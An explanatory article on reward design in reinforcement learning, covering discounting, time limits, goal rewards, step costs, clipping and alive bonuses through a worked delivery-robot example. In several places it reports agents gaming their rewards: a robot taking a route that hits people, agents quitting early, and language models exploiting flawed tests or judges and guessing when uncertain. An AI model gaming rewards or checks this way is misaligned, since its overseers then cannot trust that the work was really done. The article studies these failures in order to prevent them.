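# Reward shaping in reinforcement learning: goal rewards, step costs, scores and safety penalties

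## How rewards determine what an agent learns

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The program, together with any robot or game character it controls, is the agent, and everything outside the agent is its environment. After each action, the environment changes and the agent receives a number, the reward, but nobody shows it the correct action. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward. Engineers have used this method to train programs that play Go and StarCraft and to control the cooling of data centres. A person has to decide in advance what earns a reward and how large it is, and small differences in that decision can produce very different behaviour.

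### States, actions and returns

The usual mathematical model for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the environment is in some state, which for a delivery robot might be its position and the positions of the people near it. The agent takes an action, such as moving one square north. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number that may be positive, negative or zero. "Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. If the robot's brakes wear with use and the wear affects whether it can stop, the state must also include how worn they are.

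A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. An episode is one attempt at the task from start to end, and the return is the sum of the rewards in it. An optimal policy has the highest expected return, meaning the return averaged over any randomness. The value function gives, for each state, the expected return from that state onward under a given policy.

Many tasks add a discount factor, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward's weight shrinks for each step of delay:

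return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The choice of γ can change which policy is best. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give an example with two loops that start and finish in the same state. One loop gives a reward of 1 immediately and then nothing, and the other gives nothing and then 2. The optimal policy repeats the first loop forever if γ is below 0.5 and the second if γ is above 0.5. Discounting also shrinks future rewards faster than people tend to expect. Autonomous driving systems often work in steps of a tenth of a second. With steps that short and a γ of 0.99, a reward has a tenth of its weight after about 23 seconds and a hundredth after about 46, so a crash one minute ahead hardly affects the discounted sum.

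Knox also points out that "discount factor" refers to two different quantities. One is part of the task definition and determines which policy is best. The other is a setting of the learning algorithm, usually 0.99 or lower in work with neural networks. It makes learning more stable, but the algorithm then optimises something slightly different from the task. Knox advises leaving out the first (setting it to 1) whenever episodes end by themselves.

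Some rewards produce a return with a plain meaning. If the agent receives −1 for every step until it reaches a goal, the expected return is minus the average number of steps to the goal. If it receives 1 for a win and 0 for everything else, the expected return is the probability of winning. But designers do not always work out what return their rewards will produce. Knox describes a user study in which experts wrote rewards for a simulated creature that needs both food and water, kept in different places. Most of them (83%) ranked the possible conditions by desirability and gave each a number. One participant chose 1 for neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and −1 for both. The ranking is sensible, but a creature that stays beside the water can collect about 0.3 per step indefinitely. Whether a long walk to the food gives a higher return depends on the total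 reward, which the ranking does not show. When the food and water were 15 steps apart, 53% of the experts had submitted rewards whose optimal policies did the task badly.

### A delivery robot with two routes

A small example makes the sums concrete. A robot has to deliver a parcel and can take either of two routes. The safe route takes 10 steps. The short route takes 4, but on the last of them there is a 5% chance that the robot hits a person. A collision ends the episode, with the parcel undelivered. There is no discounting. The designer has three numbers to choose:

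- R, the goal reward, paid once on delivery;
- c, the step cost, which the robot loses at every step;
- P, the safety penalty, which it loses if it hits someone.

The safe route returns R − 10c every time. The short route returns R − 4c with probability 0.95 and −P − 4c with probability 0.05, so its expected return is 0.95R − 0.05P − 4c. The safe route is better when

R − 10c > 0.95R − 0.05P − 4c,

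which simplifies to R + P > 120c. In words, the short route saves six step costs and gives up, one time in twenty, both the delivery and the penalty. The goal reward appears next to the penalty because a collision forfeits it.

With R = 10 and c = 0.1, the right-hand side is 12, so the break-even penalty is 2, at which both routes return 9. With any smaller penalty, the optimal policy takes the short route on every delivery and hits a person in about one delivery out of twenty. This collision rate stays the same as P rises towards 2, because the optimal policy switches routes only once P exceeds 2.

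A value function records the total reward an agent can expect from each state onward. In the same example with P = 2, the state one step from the end of the safe route is worth 10 − 0.1 = 9.9. The state one step from the end of the short route is worth 9.5 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 9.3, which is lower because the robot still faces the risk.

### Multiplying the rewards, and adding to them

Suppose the designer multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Every return grows by that factor, so the order of the policies stays as it was and the same policy is best. In the robot's case R, P and c all grow together and the inequality R + P > 120c is unaffected. Only the ratios between the numbers matter to the choice of route, and a penalty of 1,000 means nothing until one knows the step cost and the goal reward beside it. (The size of the numbers can still affect how well a particular algorithm learns.)

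Adding a constant, however, can change what the agent learns. If the designer adds k to the reward at every step, an episode of n steps gains nk, so long episodes gain more than short ones. Knox states that this is harmless only if all possible courses of action from any given state last equally long. Tasks with a fixed number of steps meet this condition. So do tasks that never end, where with discounting every policy gains the same amount, k + γk + γ²k + … = k/(1 − γ). Tasks that end on success or failure generally do not meet it, and these include most tasks in which safety is at issue.

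For the robot, the safe route gains 10k and the short route 4k, and the condition for safety becomes R + P > 120(c − k). Shifts of a tenth of a point are enough to reverse the choice in either direction:

| Rewards | Safe route | Short route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 10, c = 0.1, P = 5 | 9.0 | 8.85 | safe |
| The same, all multiplied by 10 | 90 | 88.5 | safe |
| The same, with 0.1 subtracted at every step | 8.0 | 8.45 | short |
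| R = 10, c = 0.1, P = 0 | 9.0 | 9.1 | short |
| The same, with 0.1 added at every step | 10.0 | 9.5 | safe |

In the third row, the designer keeps the penalty and the goal reward the same and raises the step cost slightly. This is enough to make the robot take the route where it hits people.

If k is larger than c, each step gives a net positive reward, and a robot with no time limit does best by never delivering anything. Something similar has happened in Hopper, a standard test in which a simulated one-legged robot earns reward for moving forward plus a small bonus for every step on which it has not fallen. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) trained agents on Hopper without discounting, and one learned to stand still and collect the bonus. Agents that could see how much time remained in the episode learned to hop, so the bonus was not the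 only cause.

### How an episode ends

Termination happens when the task itself ends, for example because the parcel arrives or the robot hits someone. No reward can follow, so the value of the final state is zero. Truncation happens when something outside the task cuts it off, typically a time limit that the programmer sets to stop the agent from wandering for ever or to give it fresh starting points. The task and its rewards could have continued.

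The distinction between termination and truncation matters because most algorithms learn a state's value by moving their old estimate towards r + γV(s′), where r is the reward just received, γ is the discount factor and V(s′) is the current estimate of the next state's value. Using one estimate to improve another in this way is called bootstrapping. At a termination the target should be r alone, but at a truncation it should still include γV(s′) to estimate the rewards that the time limit cut off.

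Treating a time limit as a termination can undo a safety penalty. Suppose a programmer limits the delivery robot's training episodes to six steps. On the safe route, the robot is then four steps short of the goal, in a state worth 10 − 0.4 = 9.6, so the full value of the route is still −0.6 + 9.6 = 9. If the program treats the cut-off as a termination, it leaves out the 9.6 and values the safe route at −0.6. The short route still finishes within the limit, so the break-even penalty rises from 2 to 194, although the rewards are unchanged. Correct handling helps only if the agent can learn that the state is worth 9.6, which it cannot do if every episode starts at the depot and stops after six steps. Pardo and colleagues therefore recommend varied starting positions.

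"Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" compares three agents trained with the same rewards on a grid, with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite one. Each move costs 1, standing still costs nothing, and episodes stop after three steps. The standard agent, which had no information about the time left and treated the time limit as a termination, always headed for the nearest goal, even when it could not get there in time. The second agent, which had the remaining time added to its state, went for the nearest goal when it was within reach and otherwise stood still. This is optimal if the task really ends after three steps. The third agent included the estimated value of future rewards when an episode was cut off, and learned to go for the 50 from anywhere. This is optimal if the time limit exists only for training. On Hopper, an agent trained by this last method in episodes of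 200 steps kept hopping for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. An agent given the remaining time learned instead to throw itself forward just before the limit, gaining some distance and falling over.

Each behaviour is right for some task, and the designer has to specify which task the agent faces. *Handling Time Limits*, in the Farama Foundation's documentation for Gymnasium, a widely used library of test environments, counts a time limit as termination when it is inherent in the task, and then requires the agent's observations to include the remaining time. It counts a robot's leaving its permitted area as truncation, on the view that the boundary is a restriction of the laboratory rather than part of the task. A designer who regards crossing that boundary as a failure in itself would have to class it as termination.

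Programmers confused termination with truncation for years, partly because Gymnasium's predecessor, Gym, reported both through a single signal, "done". The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains why the developers split the signal in two. It reports that in July 2022, only one of the top four search results for tutorials on DQN, a standard algorithm, handled truncation correctly. Simulated walking robots commonly run under a limit of 1,000 steps, and *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant improvements from correct handling, above all on tasks where agents often reach the limit. More recent work, such as *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), follows the distinction as standard practice.

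### Three meanings of "the reward"

People use the phrase "the reward" for at least three things, and much confusion about reward design comes from running them together.

The designer's goal is usually qualitative. For the delivery robot, it is something like prompt deliveries and no injuries. The task's own reward is the designer's attempt to express this goal in numbers, here R, c and P, and is also used to judge a finished policy. The training reward is what the learning algorithm receives. It may include extra rewards, called shaping rewards, such as a small bonus for each metre of progress towards the address. The designer adds these to speed up learning and does not value them for their own sake.

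The task's own reward can fail to match what the designer wants. Knox calls a reward function aligned when it ranks outcomes, and gambles between outcomes, in the same order as the person it serves. For example, a reward function for a car trip might give 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. This puts the three outcomes in the right order, but a policy that arrives nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the return for staying parked. Few passengers would prefer that gamble to staying parked. The sizes of the rewards therefore have to be right, as well as their signs and order.

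The training reward can also differ from the task's own reward, and often nobody can tell by how much because only the training reward is written down. According to Knox, most reinforcement learning problems have a single reward function with the shaping already mixed in. He and his colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and found shaping in 13. They examined eight of those 13 in detail; none specified which rewards were shaping and which expressed the aim of the task, and only two acknowledged using shaping. Knox recommends that designers write the task's own reward first, without shaping, keep any shaping in a separate function, and plot both returns during training. If the shaped return rises while the other does not, the agent is getting better at collecting the shaping rewards.

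### Sparse and dense rewards, and the word "shaping"

Designers use shaping because sparse rewards are hard to learn from. A reward is sparse if it is zero, or the same, at almost every step and changes only on rare events, as when a robot receives 10 on delivery and nothing before. A dense reward, such as one for each metre of progress, varies from step to step and so gives the algorithm frequent feedback. Sparse rewards are easier to get right, since the designer only has to recognise success. But an untrained agent moves more or less at random, and until it happens to reach the goal, every policy it tries appears equally good. A plain step cost does not solve this, since it is the same whether the robot moves towards the delivery address or away from it.

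The term "shaping" comes from animal training, where trainers face the same difficulty. The American psychologist B. F. Skinner and his colleagues once tried to teach a pigeon to bowl by swiping a wooden ball with its beak. They waited for a swipe to reward, but none came. So they rewarded anything that even slightly resembled one, at first merely looking at the ball, and then only responses that were progressively closer to a swipe. Within minutes the pigeon was knocking the ball off the walls of its box. Skinner called the method shaping. It works by successive approximation, in which the trainer rewards a rough version of the behaviour, then stops rewarding that version and rewards only a closer one.

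Reinforcement learning uses Skinner's term "shaping" but usually leaves out part of his method. Skinner stopped feeding his pigeon for looking at the ball as soon as it could do more than look. A robot's shaping reward usually stays in place until training ends, so the robot learns the best policy for the task reward and the shaping reward combined, which may not be the best policy for the task. Some researchers do gradually remove the shaping reward during training. Shaping rewards based on a potential function, which assigns a number to each state, leave the optimal policy unchanged under certain conditions. Knox holds that designers should treat any other shaping reward as unsafe until someone shows that it does not change which policy is best.

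## Large rewards for reaching the goal

An agent receives a goal reward once, when it reaches the desired end state. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2023) strictly defines the reward as 1 on any step that takes the agent from outside the set of goal states into it, and 0 on every other step. After arriving, the agent cannot earn anything more. Without this condition, it could step out of the goal and back in to collect the reward again.

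If there is no discounting and no other reward, any positive goal reward R gives the same optimal policy, the one most likely to reach the goal. For the delivery robot, the safe route has an expected return of R and the short route 0.95R.

The main merit of a goal reward is that it depends only on the outcome. Knox advises designers to specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them, and quotes the standard textbooks in support. Suppose a designer instead subtracts 1 for every step that does not lead towards the goal. That reward becomes wrong if someone moves the goal, or if the designer was mistaken about which steps lead there. A goal reward remains correct in both cases and leaves the agent free to find a method the designer had not thought of, although it may be one the designer would have ruled out.

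### Finding the goal for the first time

Müller and Kudenko (2026) point out in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* that all unsuccessful attempts have the same return. The size of a goal reward therefore has no effect before the first success. For example, raising the reward R for delivering a parcel from 10 to 10 million makes no difference to a robot that has never delivered one.

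The first success therefore has to come by luck, which quickly becomes less likely as tasks get longer. If success takes N particular actions in a row and a random agent picks each with probability p, it succeeds with probability p^N. Suppose the delivery robot moves at random in one of four directions and has to get every move right. It completes the 4 steps of the short route about once in 256 attempts, and the 10 steps of the safe route about once in a million. (A real robot could often recover from a wrong turn, so these figures are too pessimistic.) Even allowing for collisions, the robot completes the short route nearly 4,000 times as often as the safe one, so for a long time almost everything it learns about success comes from the route on which it can hit people.

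The best-known example of this difficulty is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game for the Atari 2600, an early home console whose games are a common test for reinforcement learning. To earn the first reward, the player must climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a platform, climb down again, jump over an enemy, climb another ladder and pick up a key. Random play earns about one reward every half a million steps, according to Salimans and Chen's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018). *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that DQN, which learned many other Atari games well, still scored 0 after 200 million frames.

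Salimans and Chen avoided the problem by changing where the agent started. They recorded one good game and first placed the agent a single jump away from the key. Once at least 20% of its attempts matched the recorded score, they moved the starting point slightly earlier in the recording, and repeated this until they reached the beginning of the game. At each stage the agent had to discover only a short stretch of the game. If a task needs N particular actions, this procedure takes time proportional to N², whereas searching from the start takes time that grows exponentially with N.

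The agent scored 74,500 points, against 71,500 in the recording and 41,098 for the best earlier method in the comparison. It was rewarded for points, not for copying the recording, and it collected diamonds that the human player had left behind. It also used a key that reappears after a while, which the researchers had not known about. But training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors and required the ability to restart from any recorded moment, which few real robots have. The policy was also fragile. When the game repeated the agent's previous action at random a quarter of the time, the average score fell to 10,000.

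Later methods made progress without a demonstration and without increasing the reward for the key. *Go-Explore* (2019) describes a system that first searches for high-scoring sequences of actions and then trains a policy to carry them out reliably. It averaged 43,763 without any built-in knowledge of the game, compared with around 11,500 for the best methods that gave agents extra reward for novelty. A year later, the agent in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which learns a predictive model of the game, roughly equalled one of those novelty methods with no special mechanism for exploration.

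### How discounting shrinks the goal reward

With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so a goal reward of 10 is worth 3.7. At 500 steps it is worth less than 0.07, so small errors in the value function can easily hide it.

A designer can try to compensate with a larger R, but the required increase grows exponentially with distance. For a goal 1,000 steps away, R would have to be about 23,000 times as large. Raising γ to 0.999 is a much simpler remedy, since a reward 1,000 steps away then keeps 37% of its value. However, learning tends to become less stable as γ approaches 1. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* reports that its agent did better on *Montezuma's Revenge* with γ lowered to 0.99, and suggests that this may have steadied the agent's value estimates when rewards were rare.

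Discounting also gives the agent an incentive to reach the goal quickly, even if the designer has set no step cost. If the delivery robot receives a goal reward of 10 and no other rewards, the safe route returns 10 without discounting and the short route returns 9.5. At γ = 0.99, each step of delay reduces the reward's value by 1%. The six extra steps on the safe route reduce it by 5.9%, more than the 5% that the robot loses through collisions on the short route, so the optimal policy switches to the short route (9.22 against 9.14). Increasing the goal reward R scales both returns equally, so it doesn't change which route is optimal.

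### Uneven rewards and clipping

Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but it can disrupt learning. A neural network learns by making many small corrections, whose size depends on its prediction error and on a setting called the step size. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) shows that when the quantities to be predicted double, the corrections to most of the network quadruple. A step size that suits rewards of 1 can therefore be far too large for rewards of 1,000.

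Learning is harder still when small and large values are mixed. In one experiment, a network had to convert binary numbers into the integers they represent. Nearly all the numbers were below 1,024, but every thousandth example was 65,535. Plain training worked best with a very small step size, because with anything larger the rare example badly disrupted what the network had learned. With steps that small, the network made almost no progress on the smaller numbers. A large goal reward that arrives once in a thousand steps can cause the same problem for a value function.

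Scores in Atari games differ greatly in scale. The highest possible scores range from 10 in *Surround* to 89 million in *Video Pinball*, according to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023). To use one step size for every game, *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which first trained DQN on Atari games, replaced each positive reward with 1 and each negative reward with −1. Later programs limited rewards to between −1 and 1, which has the same effect on whole-number scores. This is called reward clipping. An agent trained this way cannot tell large rewards from small ones, as the 2013 paper warned, so it maximises how often it scores rather than how much.

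In *Ms. Pac-Man*, eating a ghost can earn 1,600 points and eating a pellet only a few, but clipping makes both worth 1. Van Hasselt and colleagues replaced clipping with Pop-Art, which keeps the true rewards and rescales the quantities that the network has to predict. Their agent learned to hunt ghosts, whereas the agent trained on clipped rewards showed no preference for them. The true rewards did not always help. In *Time Pilot*, the Pop-Art agent went straight for a valuable mothership, while the clipped agent shot at anything that moved and ended with more points. The researchers attributed this partly to discounting, because with γ = 0.99 both agents considered only the next dozen or so seconds. Across 57 games, Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping in 32, and its median improvement was only 0.4%. Clipping evidently suits Atari games, where frequent scoring usually leads to a high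 score. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that most of the leading Atari agents had by then switched to a method that compresses large values instead of cutting them off.

Clipping can make safety penalties ineffective. Knox gives the example of a designer who sets −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for arriving, which a clipping algorithm turns into −1 and +1. For the delivery robot with R = 10, c = 0.1 and P = 1,000, the safe route returns 9 and the short route −40.9. If the algorithm clips each step's reward to between −1 and 1, the safe route returns 0.1 and the short route 0.6, so the robot learns to take the short route. Raising P to a million would not change this. The designer might not notice, because the clipping usually happens inside the learning program and the reward function still shows the full penalty.

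### When only the risky route arrives in time

A large goal reward can make an agent safer or more dangerous, depending on whether a safe policy can reach the goal. In the original robot example, the safe route is better when R + P > 120c, so a larger R helps. With c = 0.1, any R above 12 keeps the robot on the safe route even without a penalty.

Now suppose that the parcel has to arrive within 8 steps or the delivery fails. This is a real deadline, so the episode terminates there. The safe route takes 10 steps and never arrives, and the robot simply pays the step cost eight times. The short route returns 0.95R − 0.05P − 4c, as before. Staying safe is better only when

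−8c > 0.95R − 0.05P − 4c,

which simplifies to P > 19R + 80c. The 19 is the number of successful deliveries for each collision. Every point added to the goal reward now has to be matched by 19 points of penalty.

| Penalty needed to deter the short route (c = 0.1) | R = 10 | R = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No deadline | more than 2 | none |
| Deadline of 8 steps | more than 198 | more than 1,908 |

A designer might start with R = 10 and P = 200, a penalty just large enough to make the safe route better, and later raise R to 100 because the robot is learning slowly. The short route would then return 84.6 and the safe one −0.8. The robot would learn to take the short route and hit a person in one delivery out of twenty, even though the penalty hadn't changed.

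Published reward functions have the same problem. Knox lists one for autonomous driving, by Wang and colleagues (2020), that gives 100 for reaching the goal and −50 for either a collision or running out of time. If we ignore its smaller rewards for speed and distance, a car about to run out of time loses nothing by crashing. A manoeuvre that reached the goal once in 100 attempts and crashed 99 times would have an expected return of −48.5, slightly better than the −50 for waiting safely.

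### Language models and correct answers

Since 2025, goal rewards have been central to training language models to reason. The model's policy is its rule for choosing the next piece of text, and an episode is one complete response. A program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. Researchers call this an outcome reward, and they call the approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this approach as a frequent part of fine-tuning.

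*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes its training rewards in detail. The first model in the paper, R1-Zero, received two equally weighted rewards, one for accuracy and one for putting its reasoning between the required markers. A program checked accuracy by comparing final answers with known ones in mathematics and by running code on test cases in programming. (Code can pass the tests and still be wrong, and a later section covers how models exploit this.) The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning, because the researchers suspected that human ideas of good reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

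During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human entrants. Its responses also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although it received no reward for either. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the final R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for the proportion of words in the right language, which slightly reduced performance.

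The sparse reward worked here largely because of where the model started. For each question, the algorithm samples 16 responses and gives each one a score:

score = (reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Training then makes responses with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If 4 of the 16 responses are correct, each correct one scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing about how to solve that question. If the model solves a question once in 10,000 tries, only about one group in 625 would contain a success. But before reinforcement learning, the model already solved nearly one AIME problem in six because it had learned from an enormous amount of text. An agent playing *Montezuma's Revenge* for the first time has no comparable earlier training.

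The formula also removes the effect of the reward's scale. *F-GRPO* (2026) gives the usual rewards as 1 for a correct response and either 0 or −1 for an incorrect one. Both choices produce the same scores, as would a reward of 1,000 for a correct response. Relative size matters again once the designer adds a reward for something else, such as formatting or language.

Models can also earn outcome rewards through lucky guesses. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that this gives them an incentive to guess when uncertain. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, a guess with any chance of being right has the higher expected reward. If a right answer earned 1, a wrong answer −1 and "I don't know" 0, guessing would have the higher expected reward only if the chance of being right was above one half. The paper describes another remedy, in which the model also states its confidence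 and is rewarded for both correctness and well-judged confidence.

### Rewards for intermediate steps

A correct final answer does not show which parts of the reasoning were sound. The problem gets worse when a model takes many actions before it receives any reward. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) cites earlier work in which sparse, delayed rewards failed to reinforce the reasoning at each step of such tasks. A process reward also scores the intermediate steps. This gives the algorithm more frequent feedback, as progress rewards do for a robot, but a person or program has to judge every step.

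Early process rewards came from people or other AI models marking individual steps. Many later methods estimate how likely the model is to succeed from each point in its reasoning. According to *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026), this usually requires generating many continuations from that point. Trained judge models can make mistakes, which the model in training can learn to exploit. For this reason, DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they scored the steps or only the answer. *VeriGate* (2026) similarly describes outcome rewards as sparse but hard to cheat if the checker is sound, and learned step rewards as denser but less reliable.

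Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, compared the two rewards directly by training a very small model, with half a billion parameters, on primary-school arithmetic problems. Their process reward was the proportion of the model's steps that matched calculations in a reference solution, with a deduction for excessive length. They also tried mixtures of the two.

| Reward | Correct final answers | Responses with valid reasoning |
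|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 53.75% | 40% |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.30% | not reported |
| 50% steps, 50% answer | 57.40% | not reported |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.10% | 60% |
| Steps only | 63.73% | 22% |

Step rewards produced more correct answers, even though the steps-only model received no separate reward for the final answer. However, that model had the lowest share of logically valid responses and the most padded solutions, although the abstract claims better reasoning. The validity figures are rough, since they come from only 45 questions, but the pattern makes sense because the reward checked calculations one at a time without requiring them to fit together. Matching steps to a reference solution also allows less freedom than a goal reward, since a model that solves the problem correctly by another method may receive less reward.

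It is unclear how far these results carry over to larger models, which already get more answers right and so learn more from outcome rewards. Several methods from 2026 still check the final answer but also check the reasoning, without relying on a learned judge. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) first trains the model to set out its reasoning in a fixed format, so that a program can pick out individual claims and compare them with known facts. It then adjusts the weight of each type of claim according to how well the model does on that type. The method requires tasks where both the intermediate facts and the answer are known.

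## Small negative rewards at every step

Without discounting, a goal reward does not favor faster policies. The delivery robot earns R = 10 whether it arrives after 10 steps or 10,000. The usual remedy is a step cost, a small amount c subtracted from the reward at every step until the episode ends. A policy that always reaches the goal then has an expected return of R minus c times its average number of steps. Since R is the same for all such policies, the best one takes the fewest steps on average, however small c is. The size of c matters when the agent can save time by taking a risk, or can avoid further step costs by ending the episode early.

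### Step costs compared with discounting

Discounting also favours reaching the goal quickly, and over short distances it has nearly the same effect as a step cost. The table shows the return for reaching a goal worth 10.

| Steps to the goal | Step cost of 0.1, no discounting | γ = 0.99, no step cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 0.0 | 3.7 |
| 200 | −10.0 | 1.4 |

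Step costs add up without limit, so over a long distance the total reward for reaching the goal can become negative, which is worse than an immediate failure worth 0. Discounting shrinks a positive goal reward but never makes it negative. A slow delivery is then worth less than a quick one but always more than none, so if all the rewards in a task are positive, the agent gains nothing by ending its episode early.

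Discounting shrinks penalties too, so an agent that cannot avoid a collision gains by postponing it. Knox gives two other reasons for not discounting tasks that end on their own: people do not seem to value outcomes this way, and the return becomes harder to interpret. A step cost is easier to interpret because it sets the weight of a second of delay relative to a delivery or a collision.

### Haste

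For the delivery robot, the safe route is better when R + P > 120c. With a goal reward R of 10 and a step cost c of 0.1, the penalty P must exceed 2. If the designer raises c to 1 because the robot wastes time in training, P must exceed 110. A tenfold increase in the step cost makes the required penalty 55 times as large because the goal reward still contributes only 10 points, while the total needed rises from 12 to 120.

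With P = 50, the safe route returns 9 and the short route 6.6 before the change, which is a comfortable margin. Afterwards the safe route returns 0 and the short route 3, so the optimal policy takes the short route and hits a person in one delivery out of twenty.

Even a step cost that looks negligible can have this effect. Knox lists a reward function that Isele and colleagues (2018) used for driving through intersections with poor visibility. It gives 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every step. A collision is 11 points worse than a successful crossing, and waiting for 100 steps subtracts 1 point. If a riskier crossing saved 100 steps, it would be optimal even if it raised the chance of a collision by up to 9 percentage points.

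### Quitting

A step cost can also give the agent an incentive to end the episode as quickly as possible by any means. If the total step cost of completing the task exceeds the reward for completing it, the agent may get a higher return by failing immediately.

Suppose that the short route is closed and the designer sets c = 2, with R still at 10. The safe route now returns 10 − 20 = −10. The robot can instead drive into a wall on its first step, which ends the episode and counts as a collision. This returns −P − 2, so hitting the wall is better whenever P is below 8. For other values of R and c the condition is

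P < 9c − R,

since the robot saves nine step costs and gives up the delivery. The next table compares the two failures for R = 10.

| Step cost | Penalty needed to prevent haste (short route open) | Penalty needed to prevent quitting (short route closed) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | more than 2 | none |
| 1 | more than 110 | none |
| 2 | more than 230 | more than 8 |

Because the journey here is short, the step cost must be unusually high before quitting is the better choice. On longer journeys, a lower step cost is enough. From n steps away, the robot gets a higher return by hitting the wall whenever P < (n − 1)c − R. With c = 0.1 and P = 2, this holds for any address more than 121 steps away.

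An untrained robot can face the same incentive even close to its destination, because it does not yet know how to get there. If it wanders for 500 steps at c = 0.1 without finding the address, it loses 50 points. With P = 20, it loses only 20.1 points by hitting the wall on its first step. The learning algorithm will therefore make hitting the wall more likely, and a robot that crashes on its first step has no chance to discover the address. Delivering the parcel is still the optimal policy, but the robot may never learn it.

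Discounting limits this effect. At γ = 0.99, the costs of wandering for ever add up to c/(1 − γ), which is 10 for c = 0.1, so any penalty of 10 or more makes the wall the worse choice. (A later section works out the minimum penalty for an agent moving along a chain of states.)

### Rewards for staying alive

The opposite of a step cost is a small positive reward for every step, called an alive bonus. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, receives one for staying upright. In the current Gymnasium version, the default bonus is 1 per step, and the robot also receives a small penalty for effort. A fall terminates the episode, and a time limit truncates it after 1,000 steps, as in earlier versions.

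The bonus implicitly penalizes falling. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 per step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and a robot that falls loses all of it. Without the bonus, an untrained robot that is penalized for effort and makes no progress would get a higher return by falling early.

In a task that is supposed to end, however, the bonus rewards the agent for lingering. Suppose the delivery robot receives a bonus b at every step and pays no step cost. When it is one step from the address, delivering the parcel earns b + R, and waiting outside for ever earns b/(1 − γ). Delivery is better only if

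R > bγ/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.99 the right-hand side is 99b. A goal reward of 10 is just enough for a bonus of 0.1, which requires 9.9, but not for a bonus of 0.2, which requires 19.8. Without discounting, no goal reward is large enough.

A deadline makes the robot deliver eventually, but not promptly. Suppose it has 100 steps, a bonus of 0.1 per step and no discounting. Going straight to the address by the safe route earns 11, while waiting nearby and delivering on the last step earns 20.

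### A hidden bonus in imitation learning

The same bias can arise when nobody has written a step reward. In imitation learning, an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. One family of methods, adversarial imitation learning, trains a second network, the discriminator, to estimate the probability D that an action in a given state came from the expert rather than the agent. The program converts D into a reward that increases with D, so the agent earns more for actions that the discriminator rates as more likely to be the expert's.

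Two common formulas for this reward are −log(1 − D) and log D. Both increase with D, but because D lies between 0 and 1, −log(1 − D) is always positive and log D is always negative. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, showed that the positive formula therefore acts as an alive bonus and the negative one as a step cost, regardless of what the expert was trying to do.

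Their simplest example has a start, a middle state and a goal. The expert goes from the start to the middle and on to the goal. A second policy goes to the middle, goes back to the start and then follows the expert's route. With the positive formula, the backward step earns about 0 because the expert never takes it. The step from start to middle earns 0.30 each time, and the step to the goal earns 0.48. At γ = 0.99, the detour has a higher return than the expert's route (1.06 versus 0.77) because it collects the 0.30 twice.

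This bias can make an imitation method look better than it is. In one test on Hopper, Kostrikov and colleagues used a discriminator that had learned nothing and output D = 0.5 for everything, so every step earned the same positive reward. Without seeing any demonstrations, the agent scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score, and beat an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. A robot earns roughly 1,000 just by staying upright for a full episode. Good results on walking tasks may therefore be partly due to the sign of the reward.

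The positive formula failed on tasks where speed mattered. A simulated robot arm had to reach a particular block as quickly as possible, or push one block next to another. The agent did not learn to imitate human demonstrations, even when given 600 of them. A third formula, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative, but it is also biased. Early in training, the discriminator can easily distinguish the agent's behaviour from the demonstrations, so most rewards are negative and the agent often learns to end its episodes early.

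Kostrikov and colleagues corrected the bias by giving the end of an episode a learned reward. After a termination, the agent enters an "absorbing" state that it never leaves, and the discriminator scores that state like any other. The state gets a high reward if the expert usually finishes quickly, because being finished then looks like expert behaviour, and a low reward if the expert keeps walking until the time limit. The robot arm then learned quickly from the same kind of demonstrations. A designer who writes rewards by hand has to check whether the agent would gain more by going on or by ending the episode.

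### Step rewards and time limits

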